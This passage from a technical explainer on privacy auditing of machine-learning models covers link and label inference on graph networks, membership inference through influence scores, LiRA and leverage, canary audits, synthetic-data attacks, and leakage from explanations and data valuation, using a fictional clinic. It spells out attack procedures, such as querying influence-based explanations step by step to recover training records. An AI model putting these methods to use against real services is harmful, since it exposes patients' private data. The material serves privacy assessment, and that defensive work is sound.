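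$$\text{score}(\text{Ana},\text{Ben})=1-\text{distance}\big(p'_{\text{Dora}}-p_{\text{Dora}},\; p'_{\text{Fay}}-p_{\text{Fay}}\big)$$

If Ana and Ben have met, Dora and Fay are close together in the graph and receive much of the same information. Other people's edits then help the attacker, because a change near Ana and Ben tends to change the predictions for both Dora and Fay. Song and colleagues include a version in which the attacker adds the nodes and watches them without editing anything.

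When the graph changes over time, the attacker repeats the edit and the readings up to 15 times, joins the changes for each node into one list, and compares the two lists. Repetition matters for a model with two classes, such as the clinic's, because a single reading can show only that the risk rose or fell. Two unconnected patients are unlikely to share the same pattern of rises and falls across fifteen readings. If the contact list changes once a day, though, collecting those readings could take the clerk about two weeks.

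Song and colleagues simulated change on LastFM and the English Twitch graph. They randomly varied every feature by up to 2%, and added nodes and links around each target at a rate of 20%. The attacker's edit doubled Emil's features. The table gives the range of AUCs on LastFM across network types. In the right-hand column, all four attacks used 15 readings.

| Attack | Nobody else changes the graph | Others change the graph |
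|---|---|---|
| GNNBleed, size | 0.97–0.99 | 0.60–0.67 |
| GNNBleed, direction | 0.97–0.98 | 0.88–0.98 |
| LinkTeller | 0.86–0.98 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Infiltration (not tested on GIN) | 0.91–0.98 | 0.62–0.67 |

Attacks that measure size are not much better than guessing once the graph changes, and Song and colleagues report an F1 of around 0.2 for the earlier attacks. Taking more readings makes the size score worse because each one adds noise.

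The direction score's F1 was weaker than its AUC. On LastFM it was 0.85 for convolutional networks, 0.78 for GIN, 0.65 for GraphSAGE and 0.54 for attention networks. These figures are somewhat generous, since they assume the right number of links and use whichever of eight distance measures worked best for each network. With a threshold taken from a single added node, the F1 for convolutional networks drops to about 0.60. F1 also fell as low as 0.4 when the graph changed very quickly, at a structural change rate of 60%.

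Two real datasets contain weekly snapshots of graphs, one linking airports by flights and the other linking borrowers by emergency contacts. Only the links change in these graphs, and most nodes have no changes nearby during the attack. With those nodes included, the size-based attacks had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.91, which at first seems to contradict the table. When Song and colleagues restricted the unlinked nodes to those whose surroundings had changed, the size-based attacks did poorly and the direction score still did well.

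The assessor should therefore find out how often the contact list and the features change, and use the size score if the clerk could finish between two updates, or the direction score otherwise. In either case, the assessor should report results for patients whose surroundings changed during the test in a separate row, because a good average may come entirely from patients whose surroundings stayed the same.

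Random sampling of neighbours interferes with both scores. If the model uses only some of Ben's contacts each time, it may include Emil before the edit and leave him out afterwards, which ruins the size score. The direction score is less affected because it can be based on other people's changes, but it also gets worse when the model samples very few neighbours.

### Reading a label from an added patient

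A single added node can also reveal something about the patient it is attached to, without any edits. If the clerk records a contact between Ana and the fictitious patient Dora, the model mixes Ana's features into Dora's prediction. The clerk can then use Dora's risk to learn something about Ana's, which the clerk is not allowed to see.

*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* tests this attack, developed by Meng and colleagues, on GNNs that use language models to turn each node's text into features. The audit covers 42 such models, which combine six ways of processing the text with seven types of GNN. It compares the added-node attack, which requires no labels, with a simpler attack that requires the labels of the target's neighbours and guesses the most common one.

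Both attacks recovered labels more accurately from models that used language models than from those with simple word-based features. The audit attributes this to a clearer separation between classes in the richer features, which also makes the models more accurate. On one citation graph, the accuracy of a convolutional network rose from 55.4% with simple features to as much as 72.3% with a language model. Some of the additional leakage may therefore just be better prediction, which also benefits an attacker with an added node. The audit's link tests compare predictions for similarity, so they don't show whether language-model features make GNNBleed more effective.

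If the model's inputs don't include Ana's label (her test result), Dora's prediction can reveal at most what the model would guess about Ana, which may be wrong. Revealing that guess is still a leak if the office meant to keep it from the clerk.

Accuracy is a poor measure here too. About three-quarters of the Regensburg patients with known status were negative, so an attacker who always guessed "not a carrier" would usually be right without learning anything. The assessor would learn more by attaching the same fictitious patient to known carriers and known non-carriers in turn, on a test copy, and reporting how many carriers the attack identifies at a low false-positive rate. The assessor should also run the test with Dora attached to nobody, because her own features account for part of her risk.

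## Testing for membership with a training record's influence

The contractor in the third threat model, who kept the model file, wants to know whether the office trained on Ana's record. To investigate, the contractor can estimate the record's training influence from the model's gradients or measure it by training new models with and without the record. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on image classifiers, which process each record separately, whereas a GNN also uses a person's contacts.

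### From one record to a change in the loss

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ records. Suppose one record $z$ now gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. At the old parameters, the average loss has zero gradient, but the extra term adds $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The parameters therefore have to move until the two gradients cancel. The Hessian $H$, a table of the average loss's second derivatives, gives the rate at which its gradient changes as the parameters move. After a small move $\Delta\theta$, the gradient of the average loss is about $H\Delta\theta$, so

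$$H\Delta\theta+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

By the chain rule, the loss on any record $z'$ changes by $\varepsilon$ times

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence function. Setting $z'=z$ gives the record's self-influence. Removing a record corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, because each record has a weight of $1/n$. The derivation assumes that the average loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one minimum), which is true of simple regression but not of neural networks.

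Suppose four patients have inputs 1, 1, 1 and 3 and labels 0, 0, 0 and 4. The model predicts $\theta x$, and the loss is half the squared error. The best slope is 1, so every prediction is off by 1 and every loss is 0.5. The Hessian is 12/4 = 3, which gives a self-influence of −1/3 for each of the first three patients and −3 for the fourth. The formula predicts that removing one of the first three would raise the loss on that patient to 0.58, and retraining gives 0.60. For the fourth patient, it predicts 1.25, but retraining gives 8. The formula works well for small changes, but removing this outlier drops the slope from 1 to 0.

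### A self-influence attack

Cohen and Giryes start from the idea that training records affect the loss on test records, but not the other way round. A full test would measure a candidate record's influence on many known non-members with the same label. To save computation, they measure only its influence on itself. They classify the candidate as a member if the model predicts its label correctly and its self-influence lies between two thresholds. They choose the thresholds that give the best accuracy on records whose membership they know.

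In their experiments, members scored close to zero, while non-members could have extreme scores. This is probably because the self-influence formula uses a record's gradient twice, and training usually shrinks a member's gradient as it lowers the loss. The model can make a confident mistake on a record it has never seen, which produces a large gradient. However, a non-member that the model predicts confidently and correctly also has a small gradient. An extreme score is therefore good evidence that a record was not in the training data, but a score near zero is much weaker evidence that it was.

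Cohen and Giryes attacked three types of image classifier, trained on between 100 and 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These are the results for ResNet18, one of the three, with 25,000 training images:

| Dataset | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Best of three simpler attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 45% | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 10% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
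| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 7% | 96.4% | 97.8% |

The attack beat simpler attacks more clearly on most smaller training sets. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, for example, its accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 84.9% for the best simpler attack.

Cohen and Giryes emphasise that the attack finds almost every member. But if one in a hundred of the people the contractor asks about is a member and the false-positive rate is 10%, only about 9% of the people it flags are members.

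To measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, an assessor needs a score that can rank records. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the attack as a baseline, ranks records by how close their self-influence is to zero. *LeakBoost* (2026) also drops the fixed thresholds, and treats every misclassified record as a non-member. Ranking the same records by loss alone is also worthwhile, because both scores depend heavily on how well the model fits the record, so self-influence may add little.

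The attack is also slow. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Cohen and Giryes approximate $H^{-1}\nabla L$ without computing the full matrix. On Tiny ImageNet, fitting the thresholds took 4.7 hours and scoring each record took 0.66 seconds. The simple black-box attack took under three minutes to fit and 0.22 milliseconds per record. The contractor would also need some records of known membership to set the thresholds, although ten gave results only slightly worse than thousands did.

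When the model was trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, the members' scores spread out and the attack usually did worse than a simpler one. An adapted version, which averages the gradient over several altered copies of the image, again outperformed the simpler attack but took 16 seconds per record.

### Measuring influence by retraining

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues measures a record's effect by training models with and without it. To test Ana's record, the attacker would:

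1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar patients, and include Ana's record in half of them.
2. Ask each model for the probability $p$ it assigns to Ana's true label, and convert it to $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the values roughly normally distributed.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with Ana and another to the values from models trained without her.
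4. Calculate $\phi$ for the office's model and compare how likely it is under each distribution:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{office}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{office}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

A high ratio points to membership. The gap between $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is Ana's average self-influence, measured by retraining and expressed as confidence instead of loss. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) credits the attack's strength to this direct comparison of training with and without the record. The gap shows how much difference Ana's record would have made, not whether she was a member. To judge membership, the attacker checks which distribution the office's model fits better.

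This comparison corrects a weakness of attacks that use only the loss. A typical patient may have a low loss whether or not the office trained on them, while an unusual patient may have a low loss only after training. LiRA compares each patient with their own baseline. With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The loss attack found none on either dataset at the same rate.

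In an offline version, the attacker uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model is more confident on that record than they are. The attacker can train these models before knowing which record to test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of models.

Shadow models take a long time to train. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that LiRA takes about six days on CIFAR-10 with one A100 graphics processor. Their own attack took about seven hours and used ten pairs of models. They first train each model to reproduce the target's outputs on the attacker's data, which shows how the target might behave on non-members. They then train it further on 100 easily predicted records from each class and use its confidence in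 those records to estimate how the target treats members.

Du and colleagues' imitative attack found 3.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.9% for LiRA, when the attackers had to train their models before learning which records to test. When they could train on the tested records, the gap was smaller: 3.6% against 2.6% on CIFAR-10 and 19.8% against 18.0% on CIFAR-100. The imitative attack may therefore suit an assessor with little computing time. However, its offline version, in which the models are trained in advance, uses other people's records to estimate how the target model treats members, so it doesn't measure the tested record's own influence.

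Both attacks need only the target's outputs, so it is unclear how much the contractor gains from having the parameters. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derived an optimal attack that depends only on the loss, under certain assumptions about the distribution of the parameters. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that this conclusion fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the model on small random batches. Its Inverse Hessian Attack uses the parameters. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the practical gains from white-box access as sometimes marginal. An assessor can start with the black-box attacks and then check whether gradients improve on them.

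*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also finds that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of the model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. The office can calculate this ratio without running an attack, but because it is an average, it can't show which patients are most exposed.

### Leverage and exposure

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Generalized Leverage Score for Scalable Assessment of Privacy Vulnerability*, derive each record's exposure exactly for linear regression with normally distributed noise. A record's exposure there depends on its leverage, $h$, which is how far the model's prediction for the record moves when its own label rises by 1. For regression through the origin with one input,

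$$h_i=\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The three patients with input 1 each have a leverage of 1/12, and the patient with input 3 has a leverage of 3/4. Leverage doesn't depend on the labels, and the leverages of all the records add up to the number of fitted coefficients, which is one here.

High leverage exposes a record because the model fits part of the random noise in its label. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a member's residual (its label minus the prediction) has variance $\sigma^2(1-h)$. For a non-member with the same input but a fresh label, the variance is $\sigma^2(1+h)$. The best attack that sees only the loss guesses "member" when the residual is small enough. Its true-positive rate is

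$$\text{TPR}=F_m\left(\frac{1+h}{1-h}\,F_m^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs the model predicts and $F_m$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. For the four patients, this gives:

| Input | Leverage | Member's residual variance | Non-member's residual variance | TPR at 1% FPR, one output | TPR at 1% FPR, ten outputs |
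|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | $0.92\sigma^2$ | $1.08\sigma^2$ | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 3/4 | $0.25\sigma^2$ | $1.75\sigma^2$ | 2.6% | 94% |

With one output, even the outlier is hard to identify as a member, because a non-member's residual can be small by chance. This is much less likely across ten outputs with independent noise. Non-members are easier to recognise. For the outlier with one output, a cutoff that wrongly rejects 1% of members correctly rejects 33% of non-members.

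The non-member in this comparison has the same features as a training record and differs only in its label. The comparison therefore checks whether the model was trained on this particular test result for Ana, which is a narrower question than the one in the membership game. The attacker would also need the training features to calculate leverage. The contractor doesn't have them but the office does, so leverage is probably more useful to an assessor than to an attacker.

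Leverage also depends on who else is in the data. If the training set included a second patient with an input of 3, each of the two would have a leverage of 9/21, or about 0.43. If the office instead deleted the original outlier, the leverage of each of the other three patients would rise from 1/12 to 1/3. Deleting the most exposed patients can therefore leave others more exposed.

The regression example also shows why members can have self-influence scores near zero even though influential records are the most exposed. In this model, self-influence equals $-nhr^2$, where $h$ is the record's leverage and $r$ is its residual. As leverage approaches 1, the model fits the record almost perfectly, so a member's score shrinks towards zero. But retraining without the record would change its prediction by $hr/(1-h)$, which typically grows as leverage rises. The results differ because an influence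 function measures the effect of giving the record slightly more weight, which is small once the model already fits the record.

Dorseuil and colleagues extend leverage to deep networks, again measuring how much a prediction would change if the record's own label changed. They estimate this from the gradients and the Hessian, without training shadow models. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the rank correlation between this measure and LiRA's scores was only about 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Restricting the calculation to the network's last layer gave almost the same figure. The measure's correlation with a record's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5% was below 0.3.

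LiRA was clearly more successful on the 2% of images with the highest leverage than on the 2% with the lowest. The high-leverage images often had unusual poses or backgrounds. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes an attack based on a similar idea, which targets records with few close neighbours because they are more likely to have a unique influence. An assessor could use leverage to choose which patients to test first, but a low score doesn't show that a patient is safe from membership inference, because the proof covers only linear models and a correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions.

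### Missed records and unreliable estimates

Xu and Tan (2025), in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, found that LiRA often misses members with low self-influence, which they define as the target model's confidence in a record minus the average confidence of models trained without it. In offline LiRA, if all records share one estimate of spread, the membership score depends only on this difference, so the correlation they report between the score and self-influence follows from the definitions. Their more informative finding is that many of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images they examined had low self-influence.

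One attack replaces LiRA's statistical test with a small neural network trained on the target model's loss and on the mean and spread of the shadow models' losses. Its scores showed no clear trend with self-influence, and it reportedly outperformed earlier attacks on three datasets. Some of the records LiRA misses may therefore be detectable from information it discards. Others may leave little trace, because the model would have treated them much the same without training on them. If LiRA flags few patients, the assessor should not conclude that the rest are safe.

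Duplicate records can hide influence too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that influence functions may overlook a group of similar training sentences when removing them has a measurable effect only if the whole group is removed. If Ana's two hospital stays produced two nearly identical records, removing either one might change very little. To test whether the office used Ana's data at all, the assessor should leave out all of her records together.

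Influence functions are less reliable in deep networks than in regression. *IMU* (2025), a paper on removing data from trained models, summarises a study by Basu and colleagues that found the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. Their accuracy varied with the network's depth, width, architecture and regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting). *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations of the Hessian by retraining GPT-2-type language models on controlled data splits. Examples that scored as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or linguistic feature in question.

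A self-influence attack can still work despite these problems, because it only requires scores that differ between members and non-members, and an assessor can measure that difference directly on known records. However, reading a score of −3 as an estimate of what retraining would do would be a mistake, as would reusing thresholds from a different model.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Influence scores can also vary between training runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. An image got a high influence score when the network saw it early in training and a much lower one when it saw it later. An assessor who scores Ana's record on one copy of the model could get a different answer after the office retrains it.

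Averaging over runs doesn't fully solve the problem. Panda and colleagues compare a record whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Both removals have the same average effect, but someone who retrains once will usually see a gain only from removing the first record, while someone who keeps the best of many runs will gain more by removing the second.

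They therefore define influence by how easily a test can distinguish models trained with a record from models trained without it. Much the same question underlies the membership game, except that here the test can use the model's behaviour on any record, not only the one in question. For training made up of many similar steps, they show that a single number $\mu$ can summarise the trade-off between the two types of error. If $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate, $\beta$ is the false-negative rate and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then

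$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

A test with a false-positive rate of 1% detects the record in about 9% of the models trained on it if $\mu$ is 1, and in about 75% if $\mu$ is 3.

Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, but the f-INE algorithm uses one. After each pass through the data, it compares the gradient for a test record with the average gradient for a random batch, once with the record of interest added and once without it. It then tries every threshold between the two resulting sets of measurements and keeps the value of $\mu$ with the largest magnitude.

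Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on data containing 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden. f-INE ranked more than 60% of those instructions in its top 20%, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method that averages gradient similarities. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less, relative to their size, across three training runs.

The contractor can't run f-INE on a finished model file, because it needs the parameters from throughout training. The office could run it while training the model, to find patients who deserve a closer test. The office shouldn't treat the resulting $\mu$ as the success rate of an attack on the finished model, because the measurements come from individual stages of training and keeping the largest value may overstate weak effects.

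### Planting records with detectable influence

An assessor who can arrange a training run can plant test records, often called canaries, and check whether an attack finds them. In the one-run version, the assessor prepares many canaries, adds each to the training data with probability one half, and trains the model once. The assessor then checks whether the attack can distinguish the included canaries from those left out.

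Canaries can interfere with one another. If two are alike, training on one lowers the model's loss on the other, which then looks like a member even if the assessor left it out. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, use influence functions to reduce this problem. Their method, IBIS, first selects training records with high self-influence. It then adds canaries one at a time, choosing the record with the highest ratio of self-influence to the strongest influence any chosen canary has on it. Finally, it adjusts the canaries' features to make them easier to detect, while penalizing pairs that the model represents similarly.

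They tested this on image classifiers with a simple loss-based attack. The table gives the average share of included canaries found over 15 runs, at a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Canaries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 5% | 6% |
| Random images with wrong labels | 22% | 33% |
| IBIS | 31% | 35% |

Guessing would find 5%, so the attack revealed almost nothing about typical images. On CIFAR-100, IBIS did only slightly better than changing the labels, which takes almost no work and is a sensible first test. On CIFAR-10, IBIS found 31%, compared with 15% for an earlier method for designing canaries, and took 1.2 hours instead of at least 96. IBIS's results varied between runs, with a low of 17% on CIFAR-10, so a single audit could miss much of the leakage. Dagréou and colleagues acknowledge that audits using many training runs still perform better.

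For the clinic, the canaries would be fictitious patients, so the assessor should train a separate copy of the model for the test. IBIS makes small changes to pixel values, so it would need adapting for features such as diagnoses, which are either present or absent. The result would show how well the training process hides unusual records, but not whether Ana's own record is exposed. The 5% false-positive rate is far above the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

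### Testing synthetic patient data

The office might keep the model private and publish synthetic patient records from a generative model trained on real records. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) describes a membership attack for this case, called Gen-LRA. The attacker can't query the generative model and doesn't know how it works. They have only the synthetic records, a reference set $R$ of real records from the same population, and Ana's record.

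The attacker estimates how common different kinds of patient are, first from $R$ alone and then from $R$ with Ana added. The score is the amount by which adding Ana raises the estimated log-likelihood of the $k$ synthetic patients most similar to her, a set written $S_k$:

$$\text{score}(\text{Ana})=\sum_{s\in S_k}\Big[\log\hat p_{R\cup\{\text{Ana}\}}(s)-\log\hat p_R(s)\Big]$$

The score is high if the synthetic data contains patients very like Ana in a region where the reference data has few. This would happen if the generative model had memorised her record. The attack measures influence on the attacker's own density estimate, which takes little compute to update.

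Ward and colleagues tested Gen-LRA on simulated data in which half of the synthetic records were noisy copies of training records. When the copies were nearly exact, simpler attacks worked about as well, including one that measures only the distance to the nearest synthetic record. With moderate noise, the simpler attacks did much worse, and Gen-LRA worked best when it combined evidence from ten neighbours. With a lot of noise, every attack did no better than guessing. Ward and colleagues also compared nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets produced by nine types of generative model. Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any other attack.

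Ward and colleagues recommend $k=10$ for a real attacker, who can't check which guesses are correct. They point out that an auditor, who knows the true members, can try every $k$ and report the strongest result. To keep chance from inflating that result, the auditor should choose $k$ using a separate set of patients. The reference set also has to resemble the office's patients, or a difference in age could again look like membership.

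## Checking what published explanations and influence scores give away

The contractor had to estimate influence from the model file, but some services calculate it and return it to users. Suppose the office returns each prediction with the five training patients who influenced it most, to show doctors why a patient got a high risk. A doctor who submits Ana's features and finds her record on the list knows that the office trained on it, without seeing the model's parameters. If the list includes test results, the doctor also learns hers.

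### Explanations that name training records

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested an influence-based explanation method that Koh and Liang proposed in 2017. It returns the $k$ training records whose removal would most change the model's loss on the query. A training record often strongly affects the model's prediction for that same record, so an attacker who wants to know whether Ana was a training patient asks for an explanation of her prediction and looks for her in the list. The attack has no false positives because everyone on the list is a training patient.

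The attacker may not need Ana's test result. In their analysis, Shokri and colleagues define the loss as the probability the model gives to the wrong class. With this definition and two classes, removing a record changes the loss by the same amount whichever label the query has.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that a membership attack is a real threat only if its precision is very high and the data meet strict conditions. An explanation that identifies records meets the precision requirement. But if the attacker knows only a few facts about Ana, Domingo-Ferrer's objection still applies, because the record might be someone else's.

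Shokri and colleagues trained logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on three datasets of about 2,000 records each. They then counted how many training records appeared in their own explanations:

| Training data | Top 1 shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients in US hospitals | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
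| US census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

With larger training sets, the share of exposed records fell slowly, but their number rose. These results come from retraining the model without each record in turn, which is practical only for small models. A service that estimates influence in a deep network might identify different records, so the assessor should test the explanations the service returns.

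In the four-patient regression from the previous section, the outlier, the patient with input 3, is the most exposed. Removing that patient moves the slope from 1 to 0, while removing one of the three patients with input 1 moves it to 1.09. Whichever patient a doctor asks about, removing the outlier changes the prediction most, so the other three never rank first, even for their own predictions.

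The experiments showed a similar pattern. When each explanation showed five records, 84% of the bird pictures among the dogs and fish appeared in their own explanations, as did the records of every child under ten in the hospital data. The result for children rests on very few people, because they made up 0.2% of the data, or about four in each training set.

Belonging to a small group did not always increase exposure. Only 1% of the census records of people under 20 appeared in their own top five, compared with 21% of all records. The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and almost nobody under 20 did, so no single young person's record had much influence. An assessor should therefore break the results down by how hard patients are to predict, as well as by age and ethnicity.

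### Recovering a dataset by repeated queries

An attacker who wants the whole training set has to get past the few records that keep reappearing. Shokri and colleagues sent 1,000 random queries and saw ten records for each, but recovered less than 2% of the photographs and about 3% of the hospital records. They then designed an attack that avoids records it has already found:

1. Submit a random query and note which record comes top, and its influence.
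2. Submit nearby queries to work out how that record's influence depends on the input.
3. Restrict later queries to inputs for which its influence is zero, so that another record comes top.
4. Repeat until no new records appear.

The attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, but only about 92 of the 2,000 census records and 81 of the 2,000 hospital records. Each recovered record uses up one dimension of the input space, so the attack can find at most about as many records as there are features. The photographs had 2,048 features, the census records 104, and the hospital records 127.

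The attack needs roughly one query per feature for each record it recovers, or about 3.7 million queries for the photographs and 10,000 for the hospital data. The attacker must also see the numerical influence scores and be able to submit impossible patient records, such as one with a diagnosis entered as 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. Hiding the scores and checking inputs would hinder the attack, but a doctor could still look up Ana.

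A simpler attack submits each record it finds as the next query. It typically recovers slightly more than the largest group of records that lead to one another, which averaged 228 of the 2,000 hospital records. This is a better test for the clinic because every query is a real patient's record and the attacker needs no influence scores.

About 36% of the hospital records never appeared in the top five for any training record, and 37% did not appear in their own top five. The two figures are also close in the other two datasets. A record with too little influence to appear in its own explanation probably seldom appears in other people's, so the quick check on each patient's own explanation also roughly indicates how much of the dataset this second attack could reach.

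### Explanations that score features

Many services explain a prediction by scoring the patient's features instead, such as by reporting that Ana's age raised her risk. These scores don't name anyone in the training data, but they can still reveal whether Ana's own record was in it. Models tend to be confident about the records they were trained on. When a model is confident about a record, small changes to the features barely change the prediction, so the scores are small. Shokri and colleagues therefore guessed "member" when the scores varied little across features.

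This worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but was no better than guessing on the census data and the diabetic patients. Explanations that name records exposed 21% and 63% of the training set on data from those last two sources, though the models were different. An office can't assume that one kind of explanation is safe just because another kind passed a test.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of the strongest membership attacks, by Liu and colleagues, the attacker masks the parts of an image that the explanation ranks as most or least important and tracks the drop in the model's confidence. On CIFAR-100, this attack identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, similarly found that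 masking the most important fifth of the pixels changed predictions more for training images than for new ones.

The explanation accounts for only part of the attack's success. Liu and colleagues also tried masking without an explanation, which also did much better than older attacks. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend running the same attack with and without the explanation and reporting the difference. Shokri and colleagues found no difference when the attacker already knew the loss.

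The review also sorts attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation. The service may return it, the attacker may work it out from predictions, or someone else's explanation may leak. The attacker may also have privileged access to the model and its training, or the owner may publish a simplified copy of the model as an explanation. The review lists influence only under privileged access, where it places Cohen and Giryes's attack. An assessor who used these categories as a checklist could overlook the office's plan, in which the service itself returns the influential records.

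A leaked explanation can also expose a patient who was never in the training data. A feature's Shapley score is a common measure of its contribution to a prediction. In a linear model, it is usually the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If each year of age adds 0.002 to the risk, the average age is 60 and Ana's score for age is 0.04, then Ana is 80. The review cites a study that recovered inputs exactly from such scores in linear regression, and another that recovered them approximately from commercial services' explanations of more complex models. The office should protect Ana's explanation as carefully as her record.

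Explanations of a GNN can also identify the nodes and links that mattered most. The only graph study in the review used such explanations to copy a model, but in the clinic network they would leak information more directly. An explanation that attributes Ana's risk to her contact with Ben discloses that contact to the doctor, who then doesn't need LinkTeller to infer it.

### Publishing a value for each record

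The office might also assign each training record a value, perhaps to pay patients for their data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, give the example of a Mayo Clinic platform through which companies buy access to patients' records. A common choice is the Shapley value, the average improvement from adding a record $z$ to subsets $S$ of the other records. With $N$ records in total and $v(S)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on $S$, it is

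$$\phi(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k-1}\big[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\big]$$

The value assigned to one person's record depends on everyone else's data, so it can reveal something about them. Suppose a model gains one point of accuracy if it has at least one record like Ana's, and further copies add nothing. To find out whether Ana's record is in the data, an attacker contributes a copy of it and asks for the copy's value. The value is 1 if her record is absent and 1/2 if it is present, because the two records then share the credit.

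The gap is less clear with real data, so Wang and colleagues apply LiRA's test to the copy's value, using 32 random samples of similar records in place of shadow models. They tested the attack on values for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a record according to the most similar training records. The AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across nine datasets and eight settings. Each test had only 200 members and 200 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Wang and colleagues present the attack as a proof of concept and expect that better attacks are possible.

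The records used to measure value can leak too. Wang and colleagues assume that the office has a separate set of records for checking accuracy, and they don't try to protect it. That set might need protection, because *Curation Leaks* (2026) finds that when a system selects training data for its usefulness to a private target dataset, the selection scores, the selected data and the final model can all reveal who is in the target dataset. Scores based on nearest neighbours in images were particularly vulnerable.

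### Why adding noise is difficult

One remedy is to add random noise to the scores, but the noise has to be large enough to hide the most influential record. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, calculated influence scores for 100 training images in a small network. Most were close to zero, but a few were many thousands of times larger. Noise large enough to hide those few would obscure the rest. Capping the scores first reduces the noise needed, but makes the most influential records look alike. Even with tight caps, the required noise was larger than the average score.

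Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with a calculation of value that counts all training records within a fixed distance of a test record, instead of a fixed number of nearest ones. The value then depends on only three counts: the number of training records, the number within that distance, and the number of those with the right label. One person can change each count by at most one, so a little noise is enough for differential privacy, which here protects one record instead of one link.

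With this noise, the attack's AUC fell to about 0.5. The values were still useful for finding mislabelled records, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.93 on three datasets even under a very strict privacy guarantee. Adding enough noise to the ordinary nearest-neighbour values made them useless for that task unless the calculation used random subsets of the data. Using subsets took much longer and still worked less well.

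The guarantee protects other patients when the office tells Ana her own value, even if several patients pool their values. It doesn't make publishing the whole list safe, because Ana's value still depends on her own record.

A third approach adds noise during training and then calculates influence from saved checkpoints of the model. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran found that only about half of the 100 most influential records under this approach were also in the top 100 when the same training was done without noise. The approach was only slightly worse at detecting mislabelled records. It may therefore be more useful to an office that wants to clean its data than to a doctor who wants to know which patients shaped a prediction.

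### What the office can offer instead

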